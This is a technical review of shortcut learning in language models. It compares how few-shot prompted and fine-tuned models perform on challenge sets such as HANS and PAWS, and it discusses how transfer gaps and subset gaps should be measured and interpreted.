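# Evaluating shortcut learning in few-shot prompted language models

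## Shortcuts, few-shot prompts and how an accuracy gap is computed

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to answer from a surface cue that usually goes with the right label, instead of doing the task. The cue can be a single word, the length of a sentence or the number of words that two sentences share. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes it as heavy reliance on "non-robust features", which help on test data from the same source as the training data but not on data from other sources. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same definition for models that work from examples in a prompt.

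The standard example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The premise "The president advised the doctor" does not entail the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president", but it contains every word of the hypothesis. In most NLI data, that kind of overlap goes with entailment, so a model that only checks for shared words will answer "entailment". The same model is right only by luck when it gives that answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge".

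The judge pair is a shortcut-supported example because following the shortcut gives the right answer, and the president pair is shortcut-countered because the shortcut gives the wrong one. A model that works from the meaning of the sentences should do about equally well on both kinds, so a gap in accuracy between them is the usual evidence that a model is using the shortcut.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and the mixture of the two

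Language models first learn to predict words in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes its weights (its internal parameters). Much of the early work on shortcuts used BERT, a 2018 Google model, which is usually fine-tuned by adding a new classifier layer on top of the pretrained network and training both.

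Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Their few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 demonstrations, each an input with its answer, followed by one new input for the model to complete. Many papers call this in-context learning. Zero-shot prompting works the same way, but with an instruction and no demonstrations.

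Prompt-based fine-tuning is easy to confuse with few-shot prompting because both use a prompt and a few examples. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) rewrote each NLI pair as a text with a blank between premise and hypothesis, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the blank. This method produces answers without any training, but they then trained the model on 16 to 512 examples per label, which, unlike few-shot prompting, changed its weights.

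Prompting may be less prone to shortcut learning than fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues argued that a model has more opportunity to exploit spurious correlations when it is more flexible and its training data are narrower, and fine-tuning combines a very flexible model with very narrow data. A handful of demonstrations contains far fewer accidental patterns to pick up. *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) added that prompting preserves the pretrained parameters, so a prompted model should lose less accuracy when the test data change.

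Results from Utama and colleagues are consistent with this account. Before any fine-tuning, their model (RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT) scored 51.1% on an ordinary NLI test set and 62.6% on HANS, a challenge set built so that the overlap shortcut doesn't work. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, its score rose to 84.3% on the ordinary set but fell to 54.8% on HANS, because it had learned the shortcut along with the task.

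As Brown and colleagues themselves pointed out, though, frozen weights protect only against shortcuts in the task data. If a misleading pattern is common across the pretraining text, it is in the weights before anyone writes a prompt. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested the internal representations of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor with similar words but a different meaning. The distractor often lay closer to the original than the paraphrase did. Instruction tuning reduced this effect in the later layers but did not remove it. Because the study measured representations rather than answers, it shows that the representations could support a shortcut based on word overlap, but not whether a prompted model uses one. The demonstrations can also contain shortcuts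 of their own. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) tested this by planting cues in them.

### MNLI and HANS

Most of this work uses MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, as its ordinary test set. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes the corpus, which contains 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. According to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), crowd workers received a premise and wrote both the hypothesis and its label, and the three labels (entailment, contradiction, neutral) were balanced.

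When data is collected this way, writers can quickly produce an entailed hypothesis by deleting some words from the premise. Du and colleagues attribute the overlap cue to that habit. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Even the 261 are weak counter-evidence, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a separate shortcut about the word "not".

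McCoy and colleagues then built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. With the subsequence heuristic, it predicts that the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. With the constituent heuristic, it predicts that the premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure, such as a clause. The table gives an example of each kind of pair, with the accuracy of BERT after fine-tuning on MNLI.

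| Heuristic | Entailed pair (shortcut-supported) | BERT | Non-entailed pair (shortcut-countered) | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | 95% | The president advised the doctor. → The doctor advised the president. | 16% |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | 99% | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 4% |
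| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | 98% | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 16% |

For each of its three heuristics, HANS has five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template generates 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. The vocabulary was chosen so that any noun could plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, which stops a model from succeeding by rejecting absurd sentences. HANS has only two labels, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for these sentences. The evaluation takes a three-label model's top answer and counts both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "non-entailment".

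BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS it averaged 97% on the entailed half and 12% on the non-entailed half, where random guessing would give 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, as in the example of the president and the doctor. BERT seems to have the capacity to do better, because its accuracy on every part of HANS rose to about 100% when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, though memorised templates may account for some of that gain.

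The finding has held up for this model. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a new run of ordinary BERT at 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three non-entailed parts. HANS is also still in use. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a study of methods for removing shortcuts, treats the non-entailed half of HANS as the equivalent of the worst-performing group.

### QQP and PAWS

The other common pairing concerns paraphrase. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs of real questions from Quora, each labelled as duplicates or not. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) noticed that QQP has very few non-duplicates with high word overlap. Among roughly 1,000 pairs made of exactly the same words, only 20% are not paraphrases, so a model that labels all of these pairs as duplicates is right about 80% of the time.

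PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) supplies the missing cases. A program swaps words or names of the same grammatical type within a sentence, and a language model filters out unnatural results. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" Swaps mostly change the meaning, so for Wikipedia sentences PAWS also includes pairs made by translating into German and back, which tends to reorder the words but keep the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and PAWS keeps only the pairs on which at least four agreed.

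The part of PAWS built from Quora questions is the natural set to compare with QQP. It uses only word swaps, and 31.3% of its pairs are paraphrases. The PAWS paper reports results on its development set, which has only 677 pairs. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on this set. A model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%.

### Two gaps that can disagree

Papers summarise such results with one of two subtractions.

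Subset gap = accuracy on shortcut-supported examples − accuracy on shortcut-countered examples

Transfer gap = accuracy on the ordinary test set − accuracy on the challenge set

In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, BERT's subset gap on HANS is 97 − 12, or 85 points. The same answers give an overall HANS accuracy of about 55%, so the transfer gap from MNLI is 84 − 55, or 29 points.

The transfer gap and the subset gap differ because accuracy on a balanced challenge set is the average of its two halves, so high accuracy on one half can offset low accuracy on the other. If a model scores 80% on MNLI, 98% on entailed HANS pairs and 56% on non-entailed ones, its HANS accuracy is 77%. The transfer gap is then only 3 points, while the subset gap is 42. Si and colleagues found a small transfer gap on HANS for GPT-3 alongside large subset gaps on two of the three heuristics.

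The transfer gap and the subset gap can also disagree in the other direction, as they do for people. Crowd workers in McCoy and colleagues' study got 76% of HANS right, against 92% for the same population on MNLI in earlier work, a transfer gap of 16 points. They found HANS harder, but they were not relying on overlap, since they scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the non-entailed ones, a subset gap of −2 points.

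So the transfer gap reflects every difference between the two test sets, including vocabulary, sentence style and the number of labels. Random guessing scores 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, a transfer gap of −17 points. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from MNLI pairs and found that current models, when answering directly, kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, an NLI set whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, the figure was 14–29%. They attribute the difference to cues in the remaining words. If they are right, shortcuts also contribute to the ordinary accuracy used to compute the transfer gap.

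### Label preference

A different weakness of the subset gap is that it can be large even when a model doesn't use overlap at all. A model that answers "entailment" to everything scores 100% on the entailed half of HANS and 0% on the other half, which is the largest possible subset gap. Every pair in HANS has high overlap, so a model that follows the overlap shortcut perfectly gets the same scores, and HANS alone can't be used to tell the two models apart.

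The control uses only non-entailed pairs and compares how often the model wrongly answers "entailment" when overlap is high and when it is low. If the rates are 60% and 20%, the model's general preference for "entailment" explains the 20%, and overlap explains the other 40 percentage points, provided that the two groups of pairs are otherwise alike. For the model that always answers "entailment", both rates are 100%, so the difference is zero. A strong preference can also hide a shortcut. If the low-overlap rate is already 95%, overlap can raise it by at most 5 points.

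BERT's result passes a rough version of this check. BERT mislabeled 16% of MNLI pairs, and two thirds of MNLI pairs are non-entailed. Even if every error had been a false "entailment", it would have mislabeled only 24% of the non-entailed pairs. On HANS, it mislabeled 88% of non-entailed pairs. Some of the difference may come from HANS's odd template sentences, but a general preference for one label cannot explain it.

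Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 favours answers that appear near the end of the prompt or are common in pretraining text. They measured this bias by replacing the test input in the prompt with a placeholder such as "N/A". They then adjusted the answer probabilities so that every answer was equally likely for the placeholder, which raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

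Newer models also favour one answer, particularly on unusual input. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, up from 52% on intact text. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy and 49% by "centred accuracy", which subtracts each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest-scoring answer.

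The averages used for centring have to come from inputs outside HANS. All HANS pairs have high overlap, so if the averages were computed on HANS alone, a boost to "entailment" caused by overlap would look like a constant preference for that label, and centring would remove the effect being studied.

### Sampling error

An accuracy gap is the difference between two noisy estimates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The standard error of the difference between two independent accuracies is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

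With 500 examples per subset and accuracies of 80% and 60%, the standard errors are 1.8 and 2.2 points. The standard error of the gap is then 2.8 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5.5 points. The measured gap is 20 points, but the true gap could easily be 15 or 25. A second model with a gap of 16 on a test of this size gives little reason to call it more robust.

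The 15,000 pairs in each half of HANS provide less information than 15,000 independent pairs would, because they come from only fifteen templates and a model's results on pairs from the same template tend to be correlated. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. On one reading-comprehension test, these were three times as large as the naive ones. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of the pairs from each template right, each half of HANS amounts to fifteen observations.

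The formula also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from measuring the gap with only one training run or one prompt. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier layer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS's subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. For a prompted model, the equivalent source of variation is the choice of prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that changing the format, the demonstrations or their order could move accuracy from near chance to near the state of the art at the time.

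### Small gaps from weak models

A model that has not learned the task can have a small gap because its accuracy is already low. Random guessing on a two-label test gives 50% on both subsets and a gap of zero. In Si and colleagues' experiments, text-curie-001, a smaller GPT-3 model, scored 40.1% on QQP and 32.1% on PAWS. Its transfer gap of 8.0 points was slightly smaller than the 9.8 points of their best model, which was far more accurate on both sets. Its PAWS score is about what a model would get by labeling every pair a paraphrase.

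Guessing on HANS can even produce a gap with the wrong sign. A model that picks at random among three labels says "entailment" a third of the time. Because the other two labels both count as "non-entailment", it scores 33% on the entailed half and 67% on the other. The resulting subset gap of −33 points could be mistaken for unusual resistance to the shortcut. High accuracy also limits the size of the gap. A model that averages 95% over two equal halves cannot have a subset gap above 10 points.

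The simplest remedy is to print the two accuracies next to the gap. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also report the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps: accuracy on the altered test minus chance, divided by accuracy on the original test minus chance. Adjusting for each test's own chance level also helps interpret Utama and colleagues' figures, where the model's zero-shot accuracy on MNLI was only 51.1%. Before fine-tuning, the model was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect accuracy on both MNLI and HANS. Afterwards, it was three quarters of the way on MNLI but a tenth of the way on HANS, so its weak starting point does not explain the damage from fine-tuning.

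## Challenge-set tests of a large prompted model against small fine-tuned ones

To test whether prompting protects a model from shortcuts, Si and colleagues compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on HANS and PAWS. They used the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002, also known as Codex, because it was the most accurate version on most of the datasets they tried first. The prompt held 16 randomly drawn demonstrations, taken from MNLI's training data for HANS and from QQP's for PAWS. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have about 350 million parameters each, were fine-tuned on the same two training sets.

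| Model | MNLI | HANS | Transfer gap | QQP | PAWS | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 91.3 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3, 16 demonstrations | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |

They concluded that few-shot prompting of GPT-3 is more robust than fine-tuning these smaller models. The PAWS figures support that conclusion much better than the HANS figures do.

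### The lower start on MNLI

A transfer gap can shrink because a model does better on the challenge set or because it does worse on the ordinary one. On HANS, GPT-3 scored 3.9 points above BERT and 1.8 points below RoBERTa. Its transfer gap is 9.7 points smaller than RoBERTa's, entirely because it scored 11.5 points lower on MNLI. Its gap is 12.5 points smaller than BERT's, and 8.6 of those points come from its lower MNLI score.

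The chance levels differ too, at 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy, GPT-3 falls from 66% on MNLI to 51% on HANS, a drop of 16 points compared with 2.3 in raw accuracy. RoBERTa falls from 84% to 54% and BERT from 79% to 43%. GPT-3 still loses the least, but its drop is about half of RoBERTa's on this measure, compared with a fifth in raw accuracy.

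A model that confuses "neutral" with "contradiction" loses points on MNLI but not on HANS, where both answers count as "non-entailment". If a model often makes this mistake, its transfer gap will look smaller than it should. Merging the two labels on MNLI as well would make the comparison fairer.

### Large subset gaps behind a small transfer gap

GPT-3's HANS score of 75.3% is an average over six groups of pairs, and an appendix to the paper lists the accuracy on each. The table's last column gives the subset gaps for the smaller BERT-base from the original HANS study by McCoy and colleagues.

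| Heuristic | GPT-3, entailed | GPT-3, non-entailed | GPT-3 subset gap | BERT-base subset gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 | −9.0 | 79 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 | 30.3 | 95 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 | 45.0 | 82 |
| Average | 86.4 | 64.3 | 22.1 | 85 |

GPT-3 has a transfer gap of 2.3 points but a subset gap of 22.1 points. Its accuracy is 8.8 points above its MNLI score on the entailed half and 13.3 points below it on the non-entailed half, so the two deviations nearly cancel in the average. A smaller cancellation occurs within the subset gap, where the negative gap on lexical overlap offsets part of the other two gaps.

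The breakdown also suggests that GPT-3 might be using the shortcut of labeling a hypothesis as entailed when it appears word for word inside the premise, as "The lawyer danced" does in "The senator near the lawyer danced". GPT-3 made this error on 46% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 58% of the non-entailed constituent pairs. Shared words alone rarely misled it, since it got 96.9% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right. A general preference for "entailment" can't explain the subsequence and constituent errors, because a preference that strong would have caused more errors on the lexical overlap pairs too.

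Difficulty could explain some of the difference between heuristics, since McCoy and colleagues allowed that the constructions they chose for one may be harder than those they chose for another. Each cell of the table also covers only five sentence templates, and results can vary widely between them. BERT scored 16% overall on the non-entailed constituent pairs, but 49% on clauses that follow "if" and 0% on the main clause of the same kind of sentence. If GPT-3 is equally uneven, its 42.2% could come from handling only two of the five templates.

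Si and colleagues thought that these gaps most likely come from pretraining but left the question open. A rough calculation supports their view. MNLI's training set has about 393,000 pairs, and McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,158 where the overlap shortcut clearly works and 261 where it fails. A random draw of 16 demonstrations has about an 8% chance of including a pair where the shortcut works and a 1% chance of including one where it fails. Most such prompts would therefore neither teach the pure form of the shortcut nor correct it. Partial overlap is also associated with entailment in MNLI, though, so the demonstrations could still have given a weaker hint.

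GPT-3's subset gap suggests that it depends less on overlap than BERT-base does. RoBERTa-large is a fairer comparison. Its published overall HANS score is 77.1%, so its subset gap can be at most 46 points. If RoBERTa-large gets about 97% of the entailed pairs right, as BERT-base did, then it gets about 57% of the non-entailed pairs right and has a subset gap of about 40 points. On that assumption, GPT-3 is about 7 points more accurate than RoBERTa-large on the non-entailed pairs, which are the ones that matter here, although its overall HANS score is lower.

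### How strong the fine-tuned baselines are

The BERT and RoBERTa accuracies match, to the decimal, those that Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) reported in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They averaged five runs and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but on HANS it kept rising until about the tenth. With the longer training, BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work, and its transfer gap was 22.0 points instead of 30.2. The HANS comparison therefore sets GPT-3 against fairly strong baselines, and prompting would have looked better against conventionally trained models.

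The averaging matters as well, since accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs.

Tu and colleagues traced the late gains to a small number of training pairs that contradict the shortcut. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise (McCoy and colleagues, counting differently, found 261). When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the highest overlap from the training data, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not change accuracy. Fine-tuning on MNLI therefore teaches both the shortcut and, slowly, some of the exceptions to it.

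They found only 247 such exceptions in QQP. PAWS sentences are also longer than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2, and their grammar is more complex. Tu and colleagues suggest that QQP has too few exceptions for a pattern this hard, which would explain why no fine-tuned model in their main comparison got beyond 43% on PAWS. The limit does seem to lie in the data, since BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85% when Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its fine-tuning data. That is well above GPT-3's 73.7%, but GPT-3 did not have those pairs in its prompt.

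### PAWS and other GPT-3 models

GPT-3's transfer gap on PAWS is 41.4 points smaller than BERT's, and most of that difference (33.6 points) comes from GPT-3's higher score on the challenge set. GPT-3 scores 73.7% on PAWS, far above the 31% that the overlap shortcut alone would give.

Whether GPT-3 can tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases is less clear. Because 69% of the pairs are not paraphrases, a model that always answers "no" scores 69%, 5 points less than GPT-3. GPT-3 probably doesn't answer "no" to everything, since its accuracy on QQP is 83.5%, but it could still lean towards "no" on the odd sentences that word-swapping produces. Separate accuracies for paraphrases and non-paraphrases would show whether it does.

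Si and colleagues also varied the model and the number of demonstrations on this task.

| Prompted model | Demonstrations | QQP | PAWS | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | −2.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| text-davinci-001 (175 billion parameters) | 16 | 72.4 | 42.4 | 30.0 |
| text-curie-001 (6.7 billion parameters) | 16 | 40.1 | 32.1 | 8.0 |

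The result for text-davinci-001 is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that prompting gives robustness. The model is very large and was tested with frozen weights and the same number of demonstrations as code-davinci-002, yet it scores 42.4% on PAWS, about the same as fine-tuned BERT. Prompting alone therefore does not explain code-davinci-002's score of 73.7%. The gap between QQP and PAWS is small for text-curie-001 because the model fails on both sets, with a QQP accuracy below the 50% expected by chance.

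Code-davinci-002 scored 5.3 points lower on QQP and 6.8 points higher on PAWS with four demonstrations than with 16. Additional QQP examples may strengthen the model's association between word overlap and "paraphrase", or they may just make it more likely to answer "yes", which helps on QQP but hurts on PAWS, where most answers are "no". Which examples are chosen may matter as much as how many. In the same paper's tests on WinoBias, a set of pronoun questions about gender stereotypes, the choice of demonstrations alone changed the gap by tens of points.

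### Tests on which both models start level

The paper's other tests help with the problem of unequal starting points. One group uses contrast sets, in which experts make a small edit to a test item that changes its correct answer. Most surface cues survive such an edit, so a model that depends on them will tend to repeat its old answer. On two of these sets, GPT-3 and the fine-tuned model began at almost the same accuracy:

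| Test | Model | Original items | Edited items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | GPT-3 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 0.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | GPT-3 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 5.5 |

A lower starting score can't explain these differences, so they are better evidence for GPT-3's robustness than the HANS result. But they don't show which cue misled the fine-tuned models, and the edits may have made some items harder for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

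The NLI results on AdvGLUE repeat the pattern from HANS. For this benchmark, automatic attacks altered ordinary test items and people filtered the altered versions. GPT-3 scored 56.4% on the altered items, and DeBERTa, a newer fine-tuned model, scored 55.5%. DeBERTa fell 35.4 points from 90.9% on the original items, while GPT-3 fell 21.7 points from 78.1%. DeBERTa's drop was larger almost entirely because its original score was higher.

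### Swapping the demonstrations

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, compared a wider range of models and added a test that accounts for the difficulty of the challenge sets. They prompted Meta's LLaMA models at four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, along with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. They compared these with fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. The tests paired MNLI with HANS and ANLI, QQP with PAWS, and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) with three harder question-answering sets. Each prompt had five demonstrations with balanced labels, drawn anew for every test item.

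The researchers adjusted each score for chance, plotted challenge scores against ordinary scores and fitted a straight line through the origin. A slope of 1 means that models keep all of their above-chance performance on the challenge sets, and a slope of 0 means they keep none. This method accounts for the prompted models' lower starting scores and the unequal chance levels, which subtracting HANS scores from MNLI scores does not. The prompted models scored lower overall, but their slopes were significantly closer to 1 than those of the fine-tuned models, and Alpaca did slightly better than LLaMA.

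A slope below 1 could still mean only that the challenge items are harder. Weber and colleagues therefore tested the models on the challenge items and varied the data they learned from. The prompted models received demonstrations from either the ordinary set or the challenge set, and the fine-tuned models trained on either ordinary data or a mixture with 20% challenge data. The fine-tuned models did far better with the mixture, while the prompted models scored about the same with either source. Across the prompted runs, the source of the demonstrations had no detectable effect (p = 0.72), whereas model size and instruction tuning did. If the runs were split evenly between the two sources, the average difference calculated from the published sums of squares is 0.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 points either way.

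They concluded that spurious correlations are only a minor problem for prompted models. The swap supports this for correlations in the demonstrations, but it can't detect a shortcut learned in pretraining. A model with such a shortcut would fail the same HANS pairs with either kind of demonstration, and its unchanged score would look like robustness. GPT-3's errors on the subsequence and constituent pairs could come from a shortcut of this kind. Five examples are also very little data for learning or unlearning a correlation.

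In a second experiment, Weber and colleagues ran 1,536 combinations of model and prompt design on the same 600 ANLI items. Accuracy differed by up to 40 points between set-ups, and the wording of the instruction mattered most. A transfer gap of 2.3 points measured with one prompt format could therefore easily be several points higher or lower with another.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

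Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) handled unequal starting points differently in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested more than 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering sets. They plotted each model's average score on the other sets against its SQuAD score and drew a trend line through the fully fine-tuned models. A model's "effective robustness" is its height above that line, meaning how far its average score exceeds what would be expected of a fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score.

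Prompted models with zero, one or four demonstrations lay well above the line. The best fine-tuned model beat the best few-shot prompted model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other sets. RoBERTa and GPT-3 compare in much the same way on HANS. The prompted model has the advantage in how much of its skill carries over, but there is little reason to prefer either one for unfamiliar questions.

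On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with text from web searches, only GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT showed extra robustness among the prompted models. The study also measured something broader than shortcut use, because its test sets differ from SQuAD in topic, style and source and were not designed to break a particular cue. For example, a model could lose accuracy on medical articles because it lacks medical knowledge.

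In one experiment, Awadalla and colleagues did hold the model fixed, fine-tuning GPT-type models on prompts with 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples. As the number of examples increased, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. This fits the view that training on a narrow dataset reduces robustness somewhat, whatever the size of the model.

### Size, pretraining and method change together

In the main comparisons by Si and colleagues and by Weber and colleagues, the prompted model differs from the fine-tuned one in more than the method. It is tens or hundreds of times larger, was pretrained on different and usually much more text, and was given only a handful of task examples, while the fine-tuned model was trained on hundreds of thousands. HANS and PAWS had also been public since 2019, so a later model's pretraining data may have included them. Any of these differences could narrow a gap.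 Weber and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison was not "fair" in this sense, and added that the makers of some challenge sets had used fine-tuned models to select items those models got wrong.

Size matters for prompted models. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS with no demonstrations and 73.2% with a few. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed near 50% however many demonstrations it received. The large model's gain only partly reflects better understanding of sentences, because the first two demonstrations also corrected a strong preference for one of the two answers.

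Prompting looks less advantageous in studies that use the same model for both methods. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022), BERT-base with zero-shot prompting was no more robust on average than the same model after prompt-based fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, found that the two methods generalise about equally well when the models are the same size. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them on artificial languages defined by formal rules. Fine-tuning did better on the language the model had learned from, but the two methods were almost equal on languages increasingly different from it. Prompting would therefore have the smaller transfer gap, measured as the score on the learned language minus the score on the others, even though it was hardly any better on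 the unfamiliar languages.

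## Comparisons that hold the model and the number of examples fixed

When prompted GPT-3 outscores fine-tuned RoBERTa on a challenge set, the reason could be prompting or the fact that GPT-3 is 500 times as large. Mosbach and colleagues separated these explanations by prompting and fine-tuning the same models with the same number of examples. Prompting had no clear advantage on HANS at any model size, and fine-tuning led by roughly 10 points at two of the seven sizes. However, most of that lead is over prompted models that scored barely above chance. The study is therefore better evidence against the claim that prompting gives robustness than for the claim that fine-tuning does.

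### Seven OPT models and 16 examples

The seven models are from OPT, Meta's family of open models, and range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. All were pretrained on the same text, so differences between them come mainly from size.

For prompting, the researchers put 16 demonstrations before each test pair and checked which of two answer words, such as "Yes" and "No", was more probable under the model. For fine-tuning, they used prompt-based fine-tuning with 40 passes over 16 examples and "Yes" and "No" as the answers. They repeated both procedures with ten different draws of the 16 examples.

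They also tried several prompt patterns. The simplest only adds a question mark after the two sentences, while the pattern from the GPT-3 paper spells out the question and the possible answers. In the main comparison, the prompted models got the GPT-3 pattern and the fine-tuned models got the simplest one. This difference probably favors the prompted models, because the largest of them did better with the more explicit patterns.

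The NLI examples came from MNLI or RTE (Recognising Textual Entailment), a small set with two labels, and the challenge test was the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Mosbach and colleagues dropped the neutral pairs from MNLI, which left two labels in nearly equal numbers. Chance accuracy is therefore about 50% on both MNLI and HANS, so this comparison avoids the unequal chance levels that complicate GPT-3's results. Merging "neutral" with "contradiction" instead gave very similar results. For paraphrase, the examples came from QQP and the challenge test was PAWS.

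### Fine-tuning's lead at equal size

In the published table of differences, a positive number favours fine-tuning, although the caption's mention of the difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning suggests the opposite. The entry for the prompted 30B model against the fine-tuned 125M model is −0.11 on RTE, and according to the text, prompting wins only when the prompted model is much larger than the fine-tuned one, as it is here.

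The table below gives fine-tuning's lead on HANS, in percentage points, when both methods use a model of the same size. Each fine-tuning run produces many versions of the weights, called checkpoints, and the columns differ in the test used to choose the checkpoint.

| Model size | RTE examples, chosen on RTE | RTE examples, chosen on HANS | MNLI examples, chosen on MNLI | MNLI examples, chosen on HANS |
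|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 350M | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.3B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7B | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7B | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13B | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30B | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The comparison is fair only in the two columns that use the ordinary test to choose the checkpoint. In these columns, fine-tuning leads by 9 to 12 points at 6.7B parameters and by 8 to 11 at 13B, and the two methods are within 2 points of each other at 30B.

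The same data can also reproduce the older conclusion that prompting is more robust, if a large prompted model is compared with a small fine-tuned one. The prompted 30B model beats the fine-tuned 125M model on HANS by 11 points with RTE examples and by 7 with MNLI examples. This advantage disappears when the models are the same size.

### Prompted models near chance

Mosbach and colleagues also published the prompted 30B model's average scores. Adding the differences to those averages gives approximate scores for the three largest sizes, with a rounding error of about a point.

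| Examples from | Size | Ordinary test, prompted | Ordinary test, fine-tuned | HANS, prompted | HANS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 6.7B | 66 | 65 | 51 | 60 |
| MNLI | 13B | 73 | 70 | 53 | 61 |
| MNLI | 30B | 71 | 65 | 57 | 57 |
| RTE | 6.7B | 62 | 63 | 51 | 63 |
| RTE | 13B | 63 | 63 | 53 | 64 |
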